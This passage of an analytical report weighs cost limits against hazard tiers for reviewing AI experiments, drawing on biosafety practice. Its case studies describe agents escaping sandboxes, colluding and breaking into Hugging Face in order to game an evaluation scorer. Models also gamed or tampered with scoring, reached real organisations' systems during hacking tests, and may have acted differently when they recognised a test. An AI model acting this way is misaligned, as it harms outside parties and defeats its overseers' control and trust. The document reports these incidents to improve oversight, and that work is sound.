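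The complaints are mostly about low-risk work. ABSA International told NIH that reporting exposures to harmless microbes or genes is burdensome and may add nothing at the national level. A respondent gave the example of a gene therapy that falls slightly outside its manufacturing specification. A patient can sometimes still receive it under a special access programme, but the hospital may need IBC approval first.

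*Innovation in biosafety oversight* describes an agreement, organised through Harvard, that lets one institution's committee rely on another's review instead of repeating it, which saves time when several hospitals run the same trial. The committee relying on the review still has to know whether its own institution's rooms and staff are suitable.

Delays were far longer at the top of the system. The two bird flu projects referred to the review group in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013. The government paused their gain-of-function experiments in October 2014, and NIAID did not release the money for them until 2019. The pause postponed the disputed experiments by more than four years, though according to ASPR the researchers used the funds for other work in the meantime. Most of that time passed while the government was deciding on a policy, before the review group received the projects.

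Whether the delay did harm depends on how useful the results were. GAO interviewed eight experts, who split evenly on whether such research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed that it had advanced scientific knowledge. If the experiments had little practical value, society lost little by waiting. But a useful finding about a flu virus might have helped more in 2015 than in 2020.

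Nobody can count the projects that scientists never proposed because they expected trouble with review. Some would have been dangerous, and discouraging those is part of the purpose of review, but others would have been harmless. *Trust, but Verify* suggests that some biosafety requirements may provide little protection for the burden they impose, because agencies added them piecemeal and many of the basic ideas date from the American biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969. Without better evidence, it is hard to defend particular precautions or to know which ones to drop.

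### No control group and very few catastrophes

The ideal test of biosafety review would randomly assign similar projects to full review or no review and count accidents. Nobody would allow this for dangerous pathogens, and serious accidents are so rare that the trial would need an enormous number of projects.

Comparisons over time are easier but less convincing. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, and Blacksell and colleagues think infections may have become less common since then. But the earlier researchers asked laboratories directly, while Blacksell's team counted published reports. Review committees also cannot take all the credit for any improvement, because working habits have changed. In an early study of typhoid among laboratory workers, 16 of the 23 infections with a known route came from sucking liquid into a glass tube by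 mouth, a practice laboratories have since abandoned.

Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States in 2008. The Congressional Research Service counted 187 organisations with BSL-3 laboratories in 2022, but it included only organisations registered to handle select agents. GAO has recommended for years that one federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, but the government had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

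A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. Suppose 50 years of research had produced no catastrophe, and the chance of one was the same every year. If that chance were *p*, the probability of 50 clean years would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is greater than about 6%. The record would therefore rule out only annual risks above about 6% with 95% confidence. A 1% annual risk of a pandemic would be intolerable, but there would still be about a 60% chance of 50 years without one.

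People also disagree about whether laboratory research has caused a major outbreak. None of the sources in GAO's 2026 review identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. But one of the eight experts told GAO that such research had caused the Covid pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. The pandemic killed millions of people, so counting it as a laboratory accident would change the assessment of biosafety review more than all 309 infections in the Lancet review.

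Smaller errors are common enough to measure. If the new federal review body audited 300 randomly chosen negative attestations and found that six were wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 2% and check whether that rate rose or fell after the rules changed. The audits would measure only whether people had classified their projects correctly, not how many of the correctly classified projects were safe.

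## Should AI experiments be sorted by risk or by cost?

Reviewing an experiment takes time and money even when nothing is wrong with it, so an AI company has to choose experiments where review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify that time and money. Sorting experiments by cost would be a convenient way to choose if the expensive ones were also the dangerous ones.

### When review is worth its price

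Review of an experiment pays for itself when

r × p × L > c + d

where

- *p* is the chance that the experiment causes serious harm if nobody reviews it
- *L* is the size of the loss if that happens
- *r* is the share of the expected harm that review would prevent, by stopping the experiment or making it safer
- *c* is the cost of the reviewers' work
- *d* is the cost of delay, including the value of good experiments that reviewers wrongly block

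For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million loss is an expected harm of $10,000. If review would halve that harm, it saves $5,000 on average and is worthwhile if the reviewers' work and the delay cost less than $5,000. This comparison requires measuring the loss, the work and the delay in the same unit. Anyone who decides how much review to require is already weighing harm against cost, if only roughly, even though people reasonably object to pricing deaths in dollars.

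If *r*, *c* and *d* are about the same for every experiment, the company should review an experiment whenever *p* × *L* exceeds (*c* + *d*) ÷ *r*. A cost limit picks out the same experiments only if spending tracks *p* × *L* well enough to put each experiment on the correct side of that threshold. Spending could do this even if it were otherwise a poor measure of how dangerous an experiment is.

An experiment's price can also affect *d*, in a way that weakens the case for review. Holding up a large job may leave expensive computers idle, so delaying a big experiment costs more than delaying a small one that is equally dangerous.

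### Four invented experiments

The imaginary company in Section 1 requires approval for jobs above $5,000. Suppose each review costs it $500 in reviewers' time and $1,500 in delay, and prevents half the expected harm. All the numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

| Experiment | Price | *p* | *L* | Expected harm prevented by review | Reviewed under the cost limit? | Worth reviewing for safety? |
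|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try a new prompt for sorting customers' emails | $200 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $5 | No | No |
| Train a model to translate repair manuals | $200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $50 | Yes | No |
| Have an agent attack a practice network with its safeguards off | $400 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $25,000 | No | Yes |
| Train a large model to attack computer networks | $500,000 | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $250,000 | Yes | Yes |

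The cost limit gives the right answer for the emails and the large attack model. But it also makes the company spend $2,000 on a safety review of the translation model to prevent $50 of expected harm, and it lets the practice attack start without review. Under a hazard rule that sorted these experiments correctly, the company would review only the two attack experiments.

Lowering the company's limit to $300 would catch the practice attack, but the added reviews could cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose the company runs 10,000 jobs a year priced between $300 and $5,000, of which 20 resemble the practice attack and the rest are harmless. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $20 million and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Reviewing only the 20 dangerous jobs would prevent the same harm for $40,000.

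Under a hazard rule, a person or program would still have to find those 20, and the table leaves out that cost. On these numbers, the company would save money as long as sorting cost less than $46 a job. That is plausible for software or a quick look by a person, but not for a committee meeting. The calculation also assumes that the sorting makes no mistakes.

Nobody knows *p* for an AI experiment, but the company doesn't need an exact figure. With a possible loss of $50 million, the practice attack is worth reviewing if the chance of harm is above 1 in 12,500, and the translation model if it is above 1 in 250. People who disagree about the exact risk could still agree on whether each experiment is above its threshold. They will disagree more about experiments near the threshold, and about new kinds of experiment whose worst outcome nobody has thought of.

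### What a cost limit does well

Two people who check a job's estimated price will usually get the same answer. A researcher who wants to avoid review can describe a dangerous project in harmless words, but disguising its price is harder. She could still split a $20,000 job into five $4,000 jobs, so the company should also limit total spending on each project.

Budgets need protection even when the work is low-hazard. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes a software developer who ran 100 coding agents at once for 30 days. The agents did mostly low-hazard work: reviewing code, sorting bug reports and writing fixes. OpenAI paid the $1.3 million bill as a research investment. The agents made 7.6 million requests at an average of about 17 cents each, so a monthly limit would have stopped them but a limit of $5,000 per request would not.

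Spending is also somewhat related to danger, because more capable models generally take more computing to train and can do more damage. The European Union's AI Act relies on this connection when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

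This is a sensible use of a proxy because developers already know the number, so regulators can ask for it before anyone has finished studying what the model can do. But ranking models by a threshold can't replace ranking the work they do (Section 1).

### The falling price of the same ability

An ability that is expensive today may be cheap next year. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index report found that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024. Training costs may not fall at the same rate.

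If the cost of training the $500,000 attack model fell tenfold each year, the company could train it for $500 after three years. The job would then fall below the $5,000 limit, although the model would be just as capable. Its expected harm might be lower if defenders had improved their systems, but not because training had become cheaper. The company could keep lowering the limit, but people run more experiments when each one costs less, so reviewers would have to read more harmless jobs.

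A compute threshold has part of the same weakness. Cheaper chips don't affect it, but better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. In August 2026 OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking abilities of its own research models.

Even on a single day, the same job can have different prices. daily.dev reports that Steinberger's bill would have been about $300,000 if he had turned off a faster service. OpenAI pays much less for its own computing than it charges customers, so the same experiment might need approval at a customer's company but not at OpenAI.

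King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects automated research to become faster and cheaper. He also warns that it could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. If he is right about both, a review threshold set at a fixed cost will catch less of the dangerous work each year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The main intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed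 suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI then let two outside organisations examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

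Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

These agents were the subjects of an experiment that people had set up. They were more like the organism in a laboratory than the investigator, so the incident is a test case for how a company should approve such an evaluation, whether a person or an AI research agent proposes it.

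### Would a cost limit have caught it?

OpenAI has not published what the evaluation cost, but it was probably expensive. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that the records of those involved often ran to many millions of tokens each. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" just to reach the internet. A limit on the evaluation's total cost might well have sent it to a manager, but a limit on each agent's spending might not have, because OpenAI divided the work among so many agents.

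In this one evaluation, more expensive runs may even have been more dangerous. OpenAI found in its technical report that agents could be more likely to take part in the unauthorised activity when they had harder tasks and used more tokens to reason. This is the best evidence for paying attention to spending. It resembles the ten-litre rule in biosafety, where a larger culture of the same organism needs more review. But agents using as many tokens to translate repair manuals would have had less reason to look for a way into another company's computers.

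The manager would also have been deciding whether the evaluation was worth its computing bill, and would probably have said yes to what OpenAI described as "routine testing". A safety reviewer would have asked what the agents could reach if the barriers failed.

A hazard rule would have flagged the evaluation more reliably, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to exploit software and had switched off safeguards. But the review might not have prevented anything. OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was secure, and a reviewer might have believed the same, which would make *r* small.

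The best chance to intervene may have come after the experiments started. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs, and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later.

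A rule requiring new approval after a containment failure would have applied before that restart. The reviewer could have allowed the tests on condition that someone monitored the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it improved that monitoring with hindsight.

An earlier incident shows that hazard rules can miss risks if they sort experiments by subject. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task during training, but the agent couldn't reach the files it needed. It tried to attack the company's own software service to get them, and failed. Anyone sorting by subject would have put the spreadsheet task in the lowest tier. The model's abilities and the systems it could reach mattered more than the topic, which makes the tiers harder to define (Section 7).

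### The price of the clean-up

OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating the incident. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. This is only part of *L*, because it leaves out Hugging Face's losses, the delays to OpenAI's research and the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

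Even the lowest estimate would justify a fairly cheap review. If a review costs $2,000 and halves the expected harm from a $4 million incident, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that incident is above 1 in 1,000. Reviewing such a complex evaluation would probably cost more than $2,000. If it cost $20,000, the chance would have to be above 1 in 100.

The investigations were also large computing jobs. METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, mostly to have AI agents read and analyse the records. Under a $5,000 limit, a manager would have had to approve that work too. Reading records carries some risk, and METR worried that its analysis agents might mislead it, but the job was surely less dangerous than the evaluation it examined. Its price would have been a poor guide to how urgently it needed a safety review.

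### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April.

The test environment, which an outside partner provided to Anthropic, had an open internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but one of the older models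 continued after recognising this.

Anthropic doesn't give the cost of the runs, but there were so many that the programme must have been expensive, and a limit on total spending might have triggered a review. But the fault was an open connection, which a cheap run could have used as easily as an expensive one. One model tried to get money for a step in its plan, failed, and found a free way to continue.

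Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem. As with the CDC's anthrax samples in 2014, a reviewer could have asked for evidence that the precaution worked, without having to predict what would happen if it failed.

The rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs is also a reason for the company to review each set-up rather than each run. With the invented $50 million loss from the table, a review that halved the expected harm from one run would save about $1,060, less than its $2,000 cost. If 1,000 runs shared a set-up and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one incident would be about 4%, and a single review would easily be worth its cost. The actual risk is uneven. Four of the six runs came from the same test, so a few faulty set-ups probably accounted for most of the risk.

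Hazard tiers would have helped only if Anthropic had put these tests in a high one. The company acknowledges that a test range containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Asking on a form whether the target was real would have produced a reassuring answer. It would have been more useful to ask what the agent was trying to do and who had confirmed that it couldn't reach the internet.

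### One rule for the budget and another for harm

A company can use both rules because a budget review can be worthwhile even when an experiment is harmless. If there is a 5% chance that the $200,000 translation model is a waste of money, the expected waste is $10,000. A manager who could prevent half of it would save $5,000, which is more than the $2,000 cost of the review. That gain doesn't appear in the safety calculation, where the same experiment scored $50.

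With both rules in place, the email experiment in the table would start immediately. The translation model would need a manager's approval, the practice attack would need a safety reviewer's, and the large attack model would need both. A manager's approval shouldn't count as a safety approval, because she may not know whether the test network is sealed.

The safety reviewer can still consider how much computing an experiment uses. She might approve a hacking test with ten agents but require a new application before anyone runs it with 10,000 or gives each agent far more time. A compute threshold could also mark the models whose experiments need closer attention.

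OpenAI's changes since the incident are mostly based on hazard. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation. For its more powerful Astra-class models, it requires this for all tool use. It has also tightened network restrictions for "high-risk or untrusted" jobs. These rules cover monitoring and containment, not who must approve an experiment, but they apply to both a $400 test and a $500,000 one.

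## Can AI experiments be given hazard classes?

To sort AI experiments by hazard, a company needs tiers that someone can apply before the work starts. NIH could base its categories on a ranking of known disease agents, but AI has no ranking as well established. Anthropic borrowed numbered levels from biosafety but applied them to models and their safeguards, so classifying experiments takes further steps.

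### What Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled "loosely" on the US biosafety levels. They concern catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that can act on their own to a limited extent. The policy put off defining ASL-4 until Anthropic reached ASL-3.

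Each level has containment measures for holding the model, such as protection against theft, and deployment measures for letting people use it. In a footnote, Anthropic said that "ASL-3" mainly refers to a set of safeguards, as "BSL-3" does, and that an "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose abilities call for those safeguards. The same number therefore covered both the model's hazard and its safeguards, which biologists rate separately as the risk group and the biosafety level.

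Anthropic later separated the classification of hazards from the safeguards. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 version, describes capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. A capability threshold resembles a risk group, and an ASL Standard the airlocks and cabinets of a biosafety level.

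A model that requires ASL-3 safeguards requires them for all its work, so researchers cannot use its level to identify which experiments need extra care (Section 1).

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and it now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic still follows the idea behind the levels by tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, but the levels are now a much weaker commitment to stop.

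### From the organism to the model

Biologists assess the organism, then any genetic change, then what people will do with it, and choose the containment last (Section 2). *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023) was an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI, by a forum writer who said he was no biosafety expert. It suggested that a pathogen's ability to spread might correspond to how fast a model can copy itself, and the severity of disease to the harm the model causes. That comparison fits a model that escapes and multiplies better than one that stays where it is and breaks into somebody else's computers, so it seems better to borrow the order of the biologists' questions than the properties of pathogens.

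The assessment would start with the model's capabilities. How the model behaves in public use is a poor guide to these, because researchers can switch off its safeguards or train it further. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by counting a model as ASL-3 if it could reach dangerous abilities after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. It also set a measurable test for one of these abilities. A model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks with nobody trying to stop it.

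### What the experiment changes

Researchers sometimes train a harmful trait into a model so that they can study it, much as a biologist might give a bacterium a resistance gene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such an experiment. Anthropic wanted to know what happens when a model learns from tasks that reward cheating. It took a large model and trained it on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. (A training environment is a task, with its tools and its automatic scorer, on which a model practises.)

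The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of its enclosure and attacked other organisations' systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly in the simulated cyberattacks, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. A risk assessment based only on the original model would have missed most of the hazard.

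Training can also produce a harmful trait that nobody wanted, as passaging can in a microbe (Section 2). A model trained by trial and reward adapts to whatever earns the reward, so it may learn to cheat if that is the only way to complete a task.

A change can also make a model safer, but the effect may not last. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data, and the model made poor predictions about human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on human viruses improved those predictions, including which variants of the Covid virus would evade immunity. Evo 2 would therefore fail the test of permanent loss that NIH applies to weakened strains, at least while anyone can download the missing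 data and resume training.

### What the experiment lets the model do

A model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can run code, use the internet or operate laboratory equipment. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, can also change which requests the model complies with.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave four GPT models 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, first directly and then inside five harnesses built for scientific research. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests in at least one of three tries. With the same weights (the numbers that training produces), it did so for 20% inside a harness called ChemToolAgent and 72% inside another called DrugAgent.

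Some harnesses made little difference. GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, was no more compliant with direct requests in any of the five harnesses than without one. Under an automated attack that reworded each request based on earlier answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model judged which answers were harmful and the researchers ran that attack only once for each combination. They also don't know which part of a harness causes the change. The differences are still large enough that a company shouldn't assume a model it tested alone will behave the same way when used as a research agent.

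Laboratory equipment adds physical hazards. King calls a system that chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain a "self-driving laboratory". The hazard depends heavily on how broad that domain is. A robot that can only mix twelve harmless pigments is much less worrying than one that can order any chemical its controller specifies.

How long a model runs also affects the hazard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it kept going. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it suspended access while it added safeguards.

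### What would contain it

For most AI experiments, the main barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to allow no internet access by default. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A microbiologist can test a filter with a harmless particle, but this check uses the model that the sandbox is meant to contain.

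Containment also has to cover an experiment's products. A researcher might copy text out of a sealed sandbox and use it to train another model, which could pick up some of the first model's undesirable behaviors. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI recommends developers track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects.

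### Six experiments in four tiers

The tiers below rank experiments by what could happen if the precautions failed. They are an illustration. No company or agency has adopted them, and a real scheme would need more detail. Section 9 covers who would apply them.

| Tier | If the precautions failed | Minimum containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little harm beyond lost work | Ordinary access controls |
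| 2 | Damage mainly to the company's own systems or research | Sandbox without internet access; complete records |
| 3 | Serious harm to outsiders | Tier 2 measures, a second independent barrier, monitoring that can stop the run, and strict control of the model and its outputs |
| 4 | Serious harm to outsiders, in an experiment that needs an open route to them | No standard set; reviewers design it for the case or make the experiment wait |

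The six experiments are invented too. "Capable" here means a model that could do serious damage with its safeguards off and the right tools.

| Experiment | Model | What changes | What it can reach | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ablation: remove one component, retrain and compare accuracy | Small | Nothing harmful | No tools | 1 |
| Tune a model to translate repair manuals, with an AI research agent writing the code | Capable | A harmless skill | Runs its own code; no internet | 2 |
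| Let an agent search for a better paint in an automated laboratory | Capable | Nothing | A robot limited to twelve harmless pigments | 2 |
| Train a model to cheat on programming tests, to study how cheating develops | Small | A harmful trait | No tools | 2 |
| Train a model to cheat in the same way | Capable | A harmful trait | Simulated tools only | 3 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation: measure how well a model attacks computer networks | Capable | Safeguards off | Live internet | 4 |

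The two cheating experiments give different models the same trait, just as the glowing gene in Section 2 went into both *E. coli* and the tuberculosis bacterium. The small model is in Tier 2 instead of Tier 1 because its outputs could spoil other research if someone mistook them for ordinary data.

The translation project has a harmless subject, but it involves a capable model running its own code. The agent in Section 6 that attacked OpenAI's software service was only trying to finish a spreadsheet task. Tier 2 containment could be the computing cluster's default setting, so that a researcher could use a model to translate repair manuals without waiting for a committee.

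The capability evaluation would move down to Tier 3 if the researchers disconnected it from the internet and gave the model a sealed copy of a network to attack. It shouldn't move any lower, because OpenAI believed in July 2026 that its own environment was sealed. A sealed test won't show how the model behaves on the real internet, so if that is the purpose, reviewers have to decide whether finding out is worth the danger. The scientists at Asilomar deferred a few experiments because no available containment seemed good enough, and this evaluation might be another such case.

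An experiment's familiar name can be a poor guide to its hazard. Ablation is a technique, and most ablations carry little risk. But removing whatever makes a capable model refuse dangerous requests is also an ablation, and it would belong in Tier 3 or 4. The current NIH Guidelines have the same problem when they treat a technique as the sign of a hazard.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic sort their experiments

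Both companies began to treat some experiments more strictly than others in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules for "workloads". After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

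OpenAI now requires its strictest security for every workload that involves an Astra-class model or a model specialised in hacking, and for all other cyber-related work. This is already a simple hazard classification of experiments, in which either the model or the subject can put a job in the top class, though it gives little guidance on jobs like the paint laboratory. OpenAI also has a practical reason not to put every job in the top class, since it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

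OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that the company's most advanced training should have no live internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted this training on 1 October after a pause. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. These reviews are tied to stages in a model's development, whereas a hazard tier would also distinguish between experiments at the same stage.

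Anthropic has sorted its training environments by risk. In 2026 it paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks and built an automated detector for attempts to escape or probe them. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the detector.

Anthropic had already found a different problem in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating and tasks that didn't work. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could use it again. During the checks, some human reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms.

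These faults matter for any hazard form. Anthropic has found that tasks a model can complete only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, and it asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution. A form could ask whether the model can do the task honestly, which biologists have no reason to ask about a bacterium when they register an experiment. That question would have been useful for the impossible tasks at OpenAI described in Section 6.

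### Safety cases for training runs

In some industries the operator of a dangerous system has to argue in writing that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes extending the idea from deployment to training, so that developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

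OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises. Its guidelines include checks on training data, tests of the sandbox and a live alarm that can pause the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

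Such a case might rest on claims like the four that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will examine in an outside review at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them: training did not give models a reason to work against their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, it has not occurred in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence against any of these claims would be a specific reason to delay.

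Hazard tiers save effort by treating similar experiments alike. A safety case covers one experiment in detail and takes much more work to prepare, so a company could reserve safety cases for Tiers 3 and 4. OpenAI's proposal already has a rough threshold, since it applies to frontier runs and not to every ablation, but someone still has to decide which runs count as frontier.

### Levels for dangerous data

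Bloomfield and colleagues propose classifying an experiment's inputs. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL-0 to BDL-4) rank biological data by what an AI model could learn from it. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes. BDL-3 includes measurements linked to how easily human viruses spread or how severe a disease they cause. BDL-4 covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms.

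Access would be stricter at higher levels. For sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing facility and receive only results that had been checked. The facility would not let them export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, which is like containing the modified organism as well as the gene.

The name refers to biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers don't correspond. A laboratory might need only BSL-2 to produce data that belongs at BDL-4. Training a biological model on BDL-4 data is an obvious reason to raise an experiment's tier, so the scheme would help with that one step of classifying an AI experiment, but it would not help with the hacking evaluation.

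The proposal covers newly created data and has no legal force. Bloomfield and colleagues call it a set of hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to acquire the most dangerous skills. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If that approach works for more dangerous properties, much of the danger could come from data in the lower levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues would have to redraw the scheme.

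### Are models too changeable to classify?

A biologist can look up an organism's usual hosts, how it spreads and often its infectious dose. Those properties will probably be much the same next year. AI developers have no comparable catalogue, and they don't agree on what to measure.

OpenAI has suggested basing common capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Unlike NIH's lethal-dose test for toxins (Section 2), perplexity doesn't measure harm directly. A model that predicts text better may be better at hacking, or it may only be better at harmless tasks.

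A model's capabilities also depend on its set-up. Lee and colleagues' results show that the harness can make a large difference, and they recommend new safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the way they work together changes. But a researcher can give a model a new tool in seconds, and a company that retested its models after every small change would spend nearly all its time testing. A tier could instead allow changes within stated limits, such as adding any tool that works offline, and require a new assessment for changes outside them.

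Deception is harder to allow for. A virus grows the same way in a test dish whether or not anyone is watching, but models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track this and set thresholds for blocking a run. Asking a model to search for holes in its own sandbox has the same weakness, because a failure to escape is reassuring only if the model really tried.

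A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. It might hide a dangerous ability, or it might act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's preliminary explanation of the break-ins in Section 6 is that its models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

A sensible system would give a model's successes in dangerous tasks more weight than its failures. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. One dangerous result could therefore be enough to raise an experiment's tier, but lowering the tier would require the model to fail repeatedly under different conditions, with testers trying hard to make it succeed.

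### Biologists also classify the unknown

The contrast with pathogens is weaker for new pathogens, which biosafety committees assess using cautious defaults until they have evidence (Section 2). Risk groups also depend partly on the world outside the laboratory, since a new vaccine can make an old disease less dangerous. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2023 levels, a model could move down if defences against its abilities improved, but not merely because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model.

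Uncertainty alone therefore does not rule out hazard tiers, because a company can put an unfamiliar model in a high tier, test it and later move routine work to a lower one. It is less clear that the evidence would accumulate as it did in biology. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs describe systems nobody had built, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". New viruses usually have relatives whose behaviour gives some clue to their own. A new model's predecessors may be a weaker guide, because developers build it to surpass them.

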